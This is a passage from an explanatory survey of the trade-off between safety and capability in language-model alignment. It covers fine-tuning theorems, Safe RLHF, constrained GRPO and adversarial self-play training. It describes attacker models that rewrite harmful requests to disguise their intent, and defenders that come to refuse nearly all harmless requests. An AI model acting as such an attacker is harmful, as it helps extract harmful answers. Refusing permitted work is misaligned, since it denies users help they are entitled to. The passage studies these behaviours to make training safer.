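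$$G_s(\theta)\le G_s(\theta_s)+L_s\,\varepsilon,\qquad G_f(\theta)\le G_f(\theta_s)-\frac{\|g\|^2}{2L_f}$$

L_s is the maximum rate at which the safety loss can change inside the allowed region. g is the gradient of the task loss at the aligned weights θ_s, and L_f limits how quickly that gradient changes. The safety gap therefore grows little if the safety loss is flat around θ_s, and task performance improves a lot if the task loss is steep there and its gradient changes slowly.

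The guaranteed improvement in the printed theorem does not depend on ε. This cannot be right, because the weights cannot move when ε = 0. The proof requires ε to be at least ‖g‖/L_f. For example, if the gradient has length 2 and L_f = 4, the theorem guarantees an improvement of 0.5 nats when the weights may move by up to 0.5. If they may move by only 0.1, the same argument guarantees 0.18 nats. With L_s = 1, the safety gap grows by at most 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

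### The experiments on Llama-2-7B

Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers by GPT-4. They treated it as the original safety data. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets including Alpaca (general instructions), Commitpackft (code changes) and Open-platypus (reasoning problems). For this step they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which here had about 8.4 million parameters.

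One experiment tested the first theorem by varying the stand-in data. Orca itself gave the smallest safety gap, followed by Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, then Alpaca with answers from an older model. The two versions of Alpaca have the same prompts, so the difference between them must come from the answers. This supports the theorem's claim that similar answers reduce the gap.

For the second theorem, Chen and colleagues used Orca as the stand-in. As they raised λ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2, the capability gap grew and the safety gap shrank. Exactly minimising any weighted sum of two losses gives a curve like this, because raising the weight on one loss can never increase that loss or reduce the other. The comparison between tasks is more informative. Commitpackft had the smallest capability gap, and Alpaca's was larger, which they attribute to Alpaca's overlap with Orca.

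However, the theorem counts only identical prompts, and two separately built instruction sets probably share few of them. The bound may therefore be close to zero for both Alpaca and the code data. A likelier explanation is that similar prompts compete for the same few trainable weights. This is a conflict in the means, which the theorem assumes does not occur.

In Case II, constraining the weights more tightly reduced the safety gap for every task. It also limited what the model could learn, and the capability gap was larger than in Case I. A plausible reason is that the constraint limits all changes to the weights, including those that would not affect safety.

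### How far the trade-off is "fundamental"

All four theorems in the paper are upper bounds. They limit how large the safety and capability gaps can be but do not prove that either gap must exist, since a model with neither would satisfy all four. The theorems therefore do not establish the abstract's claim that fine-tuning for capability "inevitably compromises safety".

The experiments cannot fill this gap, because Orca's general instructions are not refusals. Chen and colleagues also measured loss on 20,000 training examples from each set and did not count harmful answers to new prompts. A higher loss on Orca may reflect only a change in writing style.

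Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested a form of overlap between real safety data and later fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-2-7B on ordinary conversations and 5,000 safety examples, chosen to be as similar to Alpaca as possible or as different as possible. They then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca with no safety term. The harmful-response rate rose from about 7 per cent to 44.7 per cent with the similar examples and 39.7 per cent with the different ones. With only 1,000 safety examples, a random choice did worse than either, at 56.3 per cent. These figures are consistent with a test on 300 answers, which would give the five-point difference between similar and different examples a standard error of about four points. Even if that difference is real, similarity explains only a small part of a rise of more than 30 points.

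Other authors have nevertheless treated the trade-off as settled. Wang and colleagues include the word "inevitably" in their definition of the safety tax. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents as a theorem the claim that safety and capability gradients are generally opposed in highly capable models. It supports this with a proof sketch based on the idea that capability comes from smoothing over patterns in the data and safety from keeping sharp exceptions, but it does not define either term precisely enough to prove anything. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) called such trade-offs poorly understood, which describes the theory more accurately. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming an unavoidable loss.

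### Proofs that something must be lost

Safety loss and task loss cannot both be near zero on a prompt where the training data conflict. Suppose the safety data always pair a prompt with a refusal and the task data always pair it with an answer. A model that refuses with probability q has a safety loss of −log q and a task loss of at least −log(1 − q). At q = 0.9, the safety loss is 0.105 nats and the task loss is at least 2.303. At q = 0.5, both values are 0.693. A bigger model or more data cannot improve this tradeoff. The same limit applies when a chemistry student and a poisoner type the same words, since the model's only input is those words.

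Proving that a method of making a model safer reduces its capability requires stronger assumptions. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) studied steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal representations while it answers. They prove that, over a certain range, a measure of alignment rises at least roughly in proportion to the vector's length. They also prove an upper limit on the probability of answering an unrelated question correctly, and this limit falls with the square of the length. For a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, under the tightest version of their bound, if one vector lowers the limit to 78.4 per cent, a vector twice as long lowers it to 74.1 per cent. A small amount of steering therefore lowers the limit only slightly relative to how much it improves alignment.

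The ceiling depends on the assumption that steering adds random noise to the scores of unrelated answers. Wolf and colleagues checked this empirically and found the predicted decline in question answering and coding. But the proof concerns steering that makes the same adjustment for every prompt, while training can change a model's answers to harmful prompts separately from the rest.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the safety loss caused by fine-tuning. It assumes an aligned model whose safety depends on a few sensitive directions in weight space. The first step of fine-tuning on an unrelated task barely moves the weights along these directions. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and if this bends the path into the sensitive directions, displacement along them grows with the square of the training time t. The safety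 loss grows with the square of that displacement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies the lower bound by 16.

Springer and colleagues call the three requirements (few sensitive directions, a harmless first step and a bending path) the Alignment Instability Condition. The result holds only early in training, and only once the bending outweighs any small overlap in the first step. They confirmed that a few directions dominate in two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, and scored how far each fine-tuning run moved the weights in those directions. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated harmless datasets from harmful ones and from sets of bad medical or financial advice, but with LoRA it did not. They did not measure the bending because it would take too much computation, so the part of the condition that forces the loss remains an assumption.

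The theorem is also narrower than the claim that alignment fragility is intrinsic to gradient descent. It covers only fine-tuning with no safety term (λ = 0 in Case I), so it does not apply to a developer who keeps training on safety data. It measures safety by the probability that the model gives to the aligned model's own answers, so a refusal in different words counts as a loss of safety. The result is still a good reason not to rely on a safety check made only at the first step.

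Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, derive a formula for what they call the unavoidable task cost of keeping alignment loss within a limit. They approximate the alignment loss by a quadratic function of the weight change, so the safe changes form an ellipsoid around the aligned weights. In tests on LLaMA-3-8B with 30 tasks, the formula predicted the measured degradation with an R² of 0.991. But the cost is unavoidable only for small changes to one model, as in Case II. Training a new model for both alignment and task performance could reach weights far outside the ellipsoid.

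### The angle between safety and capability

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, describes the trade-off by a single angle. The model's internal representation of a text is a long list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with d dimensions. Young assumes that safety increases along one direction in this space and capability along another, with an angle α between them. Training may shift the representation by a distance of at most B, a simplified version of the KL penalty. The greatest safety gain Δ_S for a given capability change Δ_C is

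$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

Young proves that for every Δ_C between −B and B, some shift reaches this value, so no method can do better within the model. The tax rate is cos² α.

| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at the greatest safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +B |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87B | +0.5B |
| 90° | 0 | B | 0 |
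| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87B | −0.5B |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −B |

The tax rate squares the cosine of the angle between the safety and capability directions, which removes its sign. The rate is therefore the same at 60° and 120°, although pushing safety as far as possible raises capability at 60° and lowers it at 120°. Young calls the trade-off at 0° unavoidable, but the formula gives Δ_S = Δ_C at that angle, so safety and capability rise together. The unavoidable conflict is at 180°. Even at 120°, 87 per cent of the greatest safety gain is available with no loss of capability.

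The sign therefore matters more than the tax rate, and researchers can measure it. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compared the weight changes that make a model more helpful with those that make it more harmless. Their cosine similarity was consistently positive but moderate, and the trade-off between the two aims was small. This result covers general helpfulness, not mathematics or code, and it concerns weights, whereas Young's theory concerns representations. Sun and colleagues apply a similar first-order test to weights, in which a safety step reduces reasoning performance only if the safety and reasoning gradients point in opposing directions.

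Young also predicts how the tax changes with model size. Two unrelated directions in a space with d dimensions overlap slightly by chance, and the square of the cosine between them averages 1/d. With 400 unrelated capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, chance overlap adds about 0.1 to the tax rate, and doubling the dimensions halves that amount. But this part does not shrink if the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the dimensions. A second part comes from real connections in the data and remains at any size. Young suggests that it likely affects chemistry and persuasive writing, which draws on the same skills as manipulation. Arithmetic and translation should lose their tax as models grow.

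The part of the tax that shrinks is a conflict in means. The permanent part resembles a conflict in aims, but only imperfectly. A model can use the same knowledge of chemistry to answer a homework question and to recognise a request for a weapon, and it can answer the two prompts differently without contradiction. Young's theory represents training as one average shift across all prompts, so it cannot describe a model that learns to tell these prompts apart. Young acknowledges that such fine distinctions may need more dimensions. The paper contains no experiments, but it proposes measuring the tax for each task in models of increasing size to see whether it falls or levels off.

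### Losses that better training can avoid

Some losses from alignment disappear under a different method, so they cannot come from a conflict between the goals of safety and capability. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged a model's weights from before and after alignment. Some of the mixtures were more accurate than either original and recovered much of the calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) that alignment had reduced. They studied alignment in general, so their results do not show that the same mixtures would still refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the loss as forgetting caused by training in stages, which also attributes the conflict to the method rather than the goals.

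A safety method can even reduce both safety and capability. SafeLoRA, which Chen and colleagues cite as an example of Case II, restricts LoRA updates to protect safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that it made Llama models safer but less capable on all four fine-tuning datasets. When Qwen-8B was fine-tuned on the science dataset Science10k, SafeLoRA led to lower safety and accuracy than ordinary LoRA.

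## Experiments that train with an explicit safety limit

The multiplier method assumes exact scores and a policy that responds perfectly to them, but a real training run has neither. Dai and colleagues ran what they describe as the first test on a language model and called it Safe RLHF. They started from Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. Many later experiments reuse their starting model, data or training recipe.

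### How Safe RLHF works

The current model writes three to six answers to each prompt. Annotators check every answer against 14 kinds of harm, such as hate speech and financial crime, and mark it safe only if it involves none of them. They then rank the answers in pairs twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other on 69 per cent of the helpfulness judgements and 67 per cent of the safety judgements, but only 62 per cent when they had to give a single overall preference.

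The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety marks. For each pair, one term in the cost model's loss pushes the more harmful answer's score above the other's. Two more terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below zero. Zero is therefore the boundary between safe and unsafe, and the developer can use it as a reference point for the limit.

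The policy then trains on the combined score r − λc with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that restricts how far one step can change the answer probabilities. After each step, the multiplier changes according to

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar c_k-d)$$

where c̄_k is a moving average of recent costs and α is a step size. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. With α = 0.04, λ = 1 and an average cost 2 above the limit, λ rises by about 8 per cent in one step. A further term in the loss keeps training the model on the original Alpaca examples, so the reward is not the only thing that protects its general ability.

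Dai and colleagues ran this cycle three times. Each round used new answers, labels and score models, with the previous round's model as the reference model. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added prompts on which it still failed. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

### What Safe RLHF achieved

Annotators judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent for the third model, Beaver-v3. Human judges' preferences also gave Beaver-v3 a higher Elo score, a rating computed from pairwise wins, by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 points for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, Beaver-v3 would win about 89 per cent of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness.

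These are preference scores, and Dai and colleagues did not test accuracy on mathematics or code. They also judged helpfulness and harmlessness on the same prompts, most of which were chosen to provoke harm. In early trials for *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) found that this favours safe models. They based this finding on GPT-4 rating Beaver-v2 as more helpful than they did. Some of the gain in helpfulness may therefore be the same gain in safety that the harmlessness scores measure.

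The three rounds changed the data, the score models and the policy together, so the overall improvement doesn't show how much the changing multiplier contributed. To isolate its effect, Dai and colleagues trained with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 5 or more improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 also did worse than Safe RLHF.

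This is surprising, because in theory the best policy within a limit is also the best policy for some fixed weight. An adaptive multiplier can find that weight, but it cannot beat the whole fixed-weight curve. The advantage must come from the course of training or from other differences between the runs. One possible cause is the KL penalty. Safe RLHF divides the combined score by 1 + λ, which makes the penalty on r − λc equivalent to β(1 + λ)/2 instead of β. At a weight of 100, this is about 50 times as strong. The formula Dai and colleagues published for the fixed-weight runs has no such division, so the runs with large weights may have drifted much further from the reference model. However, the two penalties are equal at a weight of 1, and Safe RLHF's is only 1.5 times as strong at a weight of 2, so this doesn't explain why moderate weights also did worse.

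### Where the limit fails in practice

A multiplier that follows a moving average lags behind the policy, which encourages the circling that the theory describes. The update rule adds another delay because the change in ln λ is proportional to λ, so a multiplier that has shrunk while the model was safe recovers slowly. If α is 0.04 and the average cost stays 2 above the limit, λ needs 7 steps to rise from 1 to 2 but 63 steps to rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

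It is less clear how much this matters for language models. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) say that constrained RLHF takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. Their alternative, C-DPO, runs DPO repeatedly and adjusts the multiplier between runs. They report higher rewards than Safe RLHF under the same limit. Wachi and colleagues object that C-DPO is also slow and unstable, because measurements of a language model's safety are too noisy to adjust the multiplier reliably, but they report no measurements of the instability.

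When the multiplier swings, the model can also break the limit during training, which matters if people are using the model to give feedback. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy run during training to meet the limit, including the slightly altered policies that the algorithm tries to estimate its next step. It proves that its algorithm does this with high probability.

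The cost model is another weak point. The first round's cost model classified 96 per cent of test answers correctly, but the models of the next two rounds were correct on only about 85 per cent. Training makes such errors more serious than these figures suggest, because the policy gains reward by finding harmful answers whose harm the cost model underestimates.

The Safe RLHF cost model can also be too strict. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested it on a novelist's question about how a character might pick a lock, paired with an answer that this is impossible without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The model gave the answer a score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues conclude that the model reacts to keywords more than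 to meaning.

They also blame the loss function. They argue that k answers to a prompt give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety marks, so as k grows the comparisons should eventually outweigh the marks and push the scores of some safe answers above zero. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, each comparison includes the safety marks of both answers, so there are two marks per comparison for any k. If each answer's score could vary freely and the labels were consistent, that ratio would be enough to keep every safe answer at or below zero. Some answers are misjudged, but more likely because the network generalises poorly.

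Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on average cost can allow harmful answers. Dai and colleagues first formulated a limit on the cost of every answer, then replaced it with a limit on the mean because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce the stricter version. Refusals with negative costs can offset harmful answers, as in the three-answer example. If every refusal scored −5 and every harmful answer +5, a limit of 0 would allow half of all answers to be harmful, and a limit of −3 would allow a fifth.

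### Aligning in two steps

Wachi and colleagues avoid moving the multiplier during training. Their method, SACPO, relies on the fact that the formula for the best policy is a product and can be split in two:

$$\pi_{\lambda}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{r}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,c(x,y)\right)$$

Here π_r is the best policy for the reward alone. The formula describes an ordinary alignment problem in which π_r is the reference model, the negative cost is the only score and β/λ is the weight of the KL penalty. A developer can therefore use DPO to train first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, without score models. If β is 0.1 and λ is 10, the second step uses a KL weight of 0.01.

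They warn against choosing one λ in advance and treating the problem as solved, since training with the wrong value solves a different problem. But they also advise against updating λ during training. Instead, they keep λ constant within each run, train several models with different values of β/λ, and choose among them by comparing the results.

A variant that takes less compute needs only two models, π_r and a cautious model trained with a λ that is deliberately too large. It averages their network weights in different proportions. This only approximates averaging the logarithms of their answer probabilities, which would give exactly the policy for the multiplier qλ when the cautious model has a share q.

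Wachi and colleagues used the same starting model as Safe RLHF. They measured helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 harmful ones, with GPT-4 comparing each model's answers to Alpaca-7B's. Training with DPO, first for helpfulness and then for safety, beat Safe RLHF on both measures. The order of the steps made little difference except at the smallest KL weight, although in theory it should make none. Results were much worse when they replaced DPO in the safety step with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and they could not explain why.

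With 83 prompts, a win rate of 80 per cent has a standard error of about four points, so small differences in safety between the variants are not reliable. The theoretical bounds give little assurance that the safety limit is met, because they grow exponentially with the error in the combined score divided by β. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 multiplies the relevant term by 7.4.

### A penalty that never changes

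Pandit and colleagues keep the weight fixed but change what it multiplies:

$$\max_{\pi}\;F(\pi)-\lambda\,\max\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]-d,\;0\right)$$

The penalty applies only to the amount by which a policy exceeds the limit. A policy gains nothing from staying further below the limit, whereas it would under the Lagrangian. The developer therefore doesn't have to find the right multiplier, because any larger value also works. In the three-answer example, the right multiplier is 1, and any fixed penalty above 1 gives exactly the constrained solution.

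This form also works when there is a duality gap. In the model with one adjustable weight, no multiplier leads to the best permitted setting, θ = 0.5, but any fixed penalty above 1.49 makes that setting the optimum. Gradient training may still miss it, because a run that starts at θ = 0.99 moves down toward 0.5 only if the penalty is above 1.98.

Pandit and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. If the reward lies between −R and R and the penalty is at least R/ε, the best policy should exceed the limit by at most ε and earn at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. The proof needs twice that penalty, 2R/ε, because two policies can differ in reward by 2R. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate penalty in their experiments and don't compute R. Despite the word "certifiable", they state that the limit still applies to the average and not to each answer.

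Their new cost model may matter as much as the penalty. It is trained on answers labelled safe or unsafe and gives scores between 0 and 1. Refusals therefore score about 0 instead of below 0, so they no longer offset harmful answers in the average, and the mean cost is close to the harmful-response rate. Annotators labelled any answer with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's apparent intent, which could encourage over-refusal. Human judges preferred the resulting language model in about 60 per cent of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, on ordinary and jailbreak prompts. This is again a preference score, and the comparison changes both the cost model and the penalty, so it does not separate their effects.

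### Limits on confidence and on the worst answers

A model's measured average cost can fall below the limit by luck, even when its true average is above it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet the limit. Its method, HC-RLHF, requires the limit to hold with a chosen probability. Algorithms of this type usually test the trained model on held-out data and accept it only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit. With 1,000 test prompts and a cost standard deviation of 5, the measured average would have to be about 0.26 below the limit for 95 per cent confidence. This protects against sampling error, but not against a flawed cost model or a few very harmful answers hidden in the average.

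Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, address those hidden answers. Their method, RAD, sorts each model's answers by cost and compares the trained model with the reference model at every position in the order. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of the answers does not exceed. The constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\!\left(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q),\,0\right)dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

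The function w sets how much each position counts. Equal weights treat all answers alike, while CVaR weighting counts only the most harmful share of answers. As before, a multiplier enforces the constraint.

The constraint is meant to make the trained model at least as safe as the reference model at every position, but it adds up only the improvements and ignores the positions where the model became less safe. With equal weights and κ = 10, a model that lowers the cost of the safest half of its answers by 20 points meets the constraint, even if its most harmful answers become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if these deteriorations vanish, which they say typically happens by the end of training.

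They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings, using three random seeds for each, and compared the results with Safe RLHF trained on the same score models. They used the training cost model to measure the share of safe answers on BeaverTails, and GPT-4o-mini to pick the less harmful answer on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts from outside the training data.

| Weighting | Safe answers (%) | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss (%) | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
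|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF itself | 93 | – | – |
| Equal | 92 ± 5 | 38 / 22 / 40 | similar |
| One position only (VaR) | 88 ± 10 | 40 / 29 / 32 | lower |
| Linear | 94 ± 3 | 34 / 37 / 29 | lower |
| Power | 96 ± 1 | 30 / 49 / 21 | similar |
| Exponential | 96 ± 1 | 28 / 52 / 20 | similar |
| Wang | 96 ± 0 | 25 / 50 / 26 | similar |
| Most harmful share (CVaR) | 97 ± 0 | 29 / 47 / 25 | lower |

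Two of the seven versions of RAD gave fewer safe answers than Safe RLHF, and the linear version's lead is within the variation between seeds, although Chittepu and colleagues claim that RAD consistently gives more. Equal weighting did not help on either test, so the gain seems to come from emphasising the most harmful answers rather than from comparing whole distributions.

The CVaR result is the clearest evidence that the average is the wrong quantity to limit. The CVaR model had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, but its most harmful answers had a lower cost and a larger share of its answers were safe. A developer who compared only average costs would have picked the less safe model. The helpfulness win rates come from the training reward model, so they are also preference scores.

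### Dropping the score models

SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues (2026), needs no cost model or multiplier. As *BSO* (2026) explains, it edits the preference data before training. If annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, it swaps the two so that the safe answer is preferred. Pairs in which both answers are equally safe keep their original order. SafeDPO then runs DPO with a safety margin, an extra term for pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. *BSO*, which proposes a rival method, notes that the margin is a heuristic not derived from the optimisation problem.

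Swapping the pairs removes the noisy multiplier, but it also removes the safety limit. In the data, any safe answer ranks above any unsafe one, however helpful the unsafe one is, and the developer cannot specify a harmful-response rate of at most 2 per cent. The final rate depends on the data, the margin and the KL weight, and the developer learns it only by testing the trained model.

### The multiplier in reasoning training

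Safe RLHF, SACPO, Certifiable Safe RLHF and RAD all measure capability by the preferences of people, GPT-4 or a reward model. A model could do well on these measures while getting worse at algebra. Testing for such a loss requires adding a Lagrange multiplier to the kind of training that produces reasoning models, usually GRPO.

In *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026) derive SAFETY-GRPO, a method with an explicit safety limit. It looks for the policy closest to the reference model whose average toxicity, or another measured property, stays within the limit. Each answer's reward is −λc, where c is the measured value for that answer and λ is a multiplier. After every step, λ changes in proportion to how far the average exceeds the limit. There is no task reward, so the method by itself preserves capability only by staying close to the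 reference model. They did not test SAFETY-GRPO. Their experiments cover other variants, which train a model to give consistent answers and raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3 to 9 points.

The method as printed has a problem that a test would probably have revealed. If the reward is −λc, the multiplier λ cancels when GRPO standardises the rewards by dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose one of four answers has cost 1 and the others have cost 0. The harmful answer gets −1.73 and the others +0.58, whether λ is 0.5 or 50. With a single limit, adjusting λ therefore does little beyond turning the penalty off at zero and on otherwise.

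*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a task reward. If the algorithm adds the reward and costs together before standardising them, raising the multiplier on one cost also raises the shared standard deviation, which weakens the reward and every other limit. Each score's influence also depends on how much it varies. In a group of eight answers with one harmful answer, a cost of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.33. If the reward has a standard deviation of 2 and both have equal weight, the cost has a sixth of the reward's influence, so rare harm has little effect on training.

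Their remedy, Constrained GRPO, standardises the reward and each cost separately before combining them, which gives reward and cost equal influence in the example. As Girgis and colleagues acknowledge, training then no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly. The multiplier λ also no longer sets how much reward offsets one unit of cost.

They tested the method on a language task that does not involve harm. They trained Qwen2.5 models to solve GSM8K problems in as few words as possible, subject to limits on wrong answers, wrong formatting and non-integer results. The constraint is therefore on capability, which they measure as accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Safe RLHF uses the same type of algorithm as PPO with a multiplier, while GDPO is an earlier method that standardises each score separately and does not learn a multiplier.

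| Model size | PPO with multiplier | GDPO | Constrained, added first | Constrained, standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60.4 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 71.2 |
| 3 billion | 64.2 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 80.2 |
| 7 billion | 89.1 | 76.8 | 73.1 | 88.7 |

Standardising first gave better accuracy than adding first at every size. At 7 billion parameters the difference was almost 16 points, because the model that added first shortened its solutions to an average of 120 tokens, compared with 257 for the model that standardised first. PPO did as well as standardising first at this size, although it needs an additional network to estimate future rewards.

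Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan driving routes, with limits on collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong direction. On real scenes, the overall score was 0.774 with learned multipliers, 0.623 with the best fixed weights and 0.651 before reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence for learned multipliers than the comparison in Safe RLHF, because the fixed weights included a set tuned to the model's known faults. However, the car stayed on the road in only 92.8 per cent of scenes, against a target of 99 per cent, so learned multipliers push training towards a limit but do not ensure that it gets there. The car also made less progress along the route than before reinforcement learning.

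*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) has since applied Constrained GRPO to language-model agents that choose clinical actions. Neither study combines a limit on harmful answers with a test of reasoning accuracy.

### Limits applied while the model answers

A developer can also enforce a limit without training the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) introduces LARA, which finds the multiplier λ with a one-dimensional search using a small set of prompts, much as one-shot alignment does, and then guides generation with the combined score r − λc. The simplest way to do this is best-of-N, where the model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest combined score.

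The multiplier is exactly the weight that controls the expected cost in methods that sample whole answers, but it is only a heuristic in methods that steer the model word by word. Best-of-N gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the generation-time methods tested and came close to models fine-tuned by direct alignment. The tests again measured helpfulness, not reasoning accuracy. The underlying model keeps all its skills because its weights do not change, but the selection step can still discard a correct answer in favour of a safer one.

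Selection works only if at least one of the sampled answers is safe. If 90 per cent of the model's answers to a prompt are harmful, 16 independent samples will all be harmful about 19 per cent of the time. The developer must also generate N answers to every request, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the selection step.

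## Experiments that train against the worst case

Because a limit on the average cost can miss a single clever prompt, worst-case training puts an opponent into the training loop to look for such prompts. The opponent is usually a policy that writes text. If π_A is the attacker, π_D the defender and s a judge's score for the answer, the problem is

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\left[s(x,y)\right]$$

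*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model as both attacker and defender. In this method, called Self-RedTeam, the model first acts as the attacker and rewrites a seed request so that its intent is harder to judge. It then acts as the defender and answers the rewritten request. In each role, the model also writes reasoning that is hidden from the other role.

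### What the equilibrium guarantees

In the theory behind Self-RedTeam, the defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and 0 for a plain refusal. Liu and colleagues prove that the defender answers every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium, where neither the attacker nor the defender can do better by changing only its own policy. The defender can score 0 by refusing everything, so its equilibrium score cannot be below 0. If it answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could switch to that prompt and push the score below 0, which contradicts that bound.

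This proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Language models sample their answers, so the proof covers only the average score, as *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose the best possible answer to the attacker's chosen prompt is a refusal, so the equilibrium score is 0. On another prompt, the defender gives an excellent answer half the time and an unsafe one the other half, which also averages 0. The attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt, so the equilibrium holds even though half the answers to it are unsafe.

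Wen and colleagues use a stricter equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender gives a best answer to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never uses. Every answer then scores at least as well as a refusal. However, the definition assumes most of this conclusion, because training cannot check answers to prompts that never come up.

Both guarantees define safety by the judge's score, and neither proves that training reaches the equilibrium. The Self-RedTeam results suggest that it doesn't. During training, the defender's answers to its own attacker became almost always harmless, but the trained Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful answers to 48.9 per cent of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak. The defender had learned to beat an attacker that was far from the worst possible one.

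### Why refusing everything can win

If the score counts only safety, a model can get a perfect score by refusing every prompt. Training can come close to producing such a model. Liu and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on Llama-3.1-8B, a method that attacks the model's internal representations instead of its prompts. The share of harmless requests that the model answered on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, fell from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent.

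Self-RedTeam rules out refusing everything by using harmless seed requests for half of its 26,000 prompts and adding a score for refusing correctly. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its answer is harmless, and another depending on whether it correctly refuses or answers the request. If both amounts are 1, a model that refuses everything scores 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, an average of 1, while an ideal model averages 2. Both models would score 2 on harmful prompts alone, so the extra score separates them only when harmless prompts are included. The attacker gains points when the defender refuses a harmless request, and loses points if its rewriting changes the seed's intent.

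*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a pure safety game. It uses only harmful seed requests and gives the top score to refusals and safe redirections. The three trained models refused about a quarter of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, another over-refusal test, but there is no figure for the original models. All 18 of the trained models' scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell. Llama-3-8B, for example, dropped from 84.5 to 75.3 per cent on GSM8K. The models did not refuse everything, probably because they started out helpful and training never directly rewarded them for refusing a harmless request.

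### Two models instead of one

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the attacker and defender should not share weights, because a model that writes attacks on request is unsafe. Its method, AdvGame, trains two models at the same time.

They also argue that the game should not be zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain should not always be the other's loss. In a zero-sum game, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good response to a harmful request. They therefore reward the attacker for drawing out the wrong kind of answer: compliance with a harmful request, or deflection of a harmless one. (A deflection offers safe, related information instead of a bare refusal.) Each player then has its own objective:

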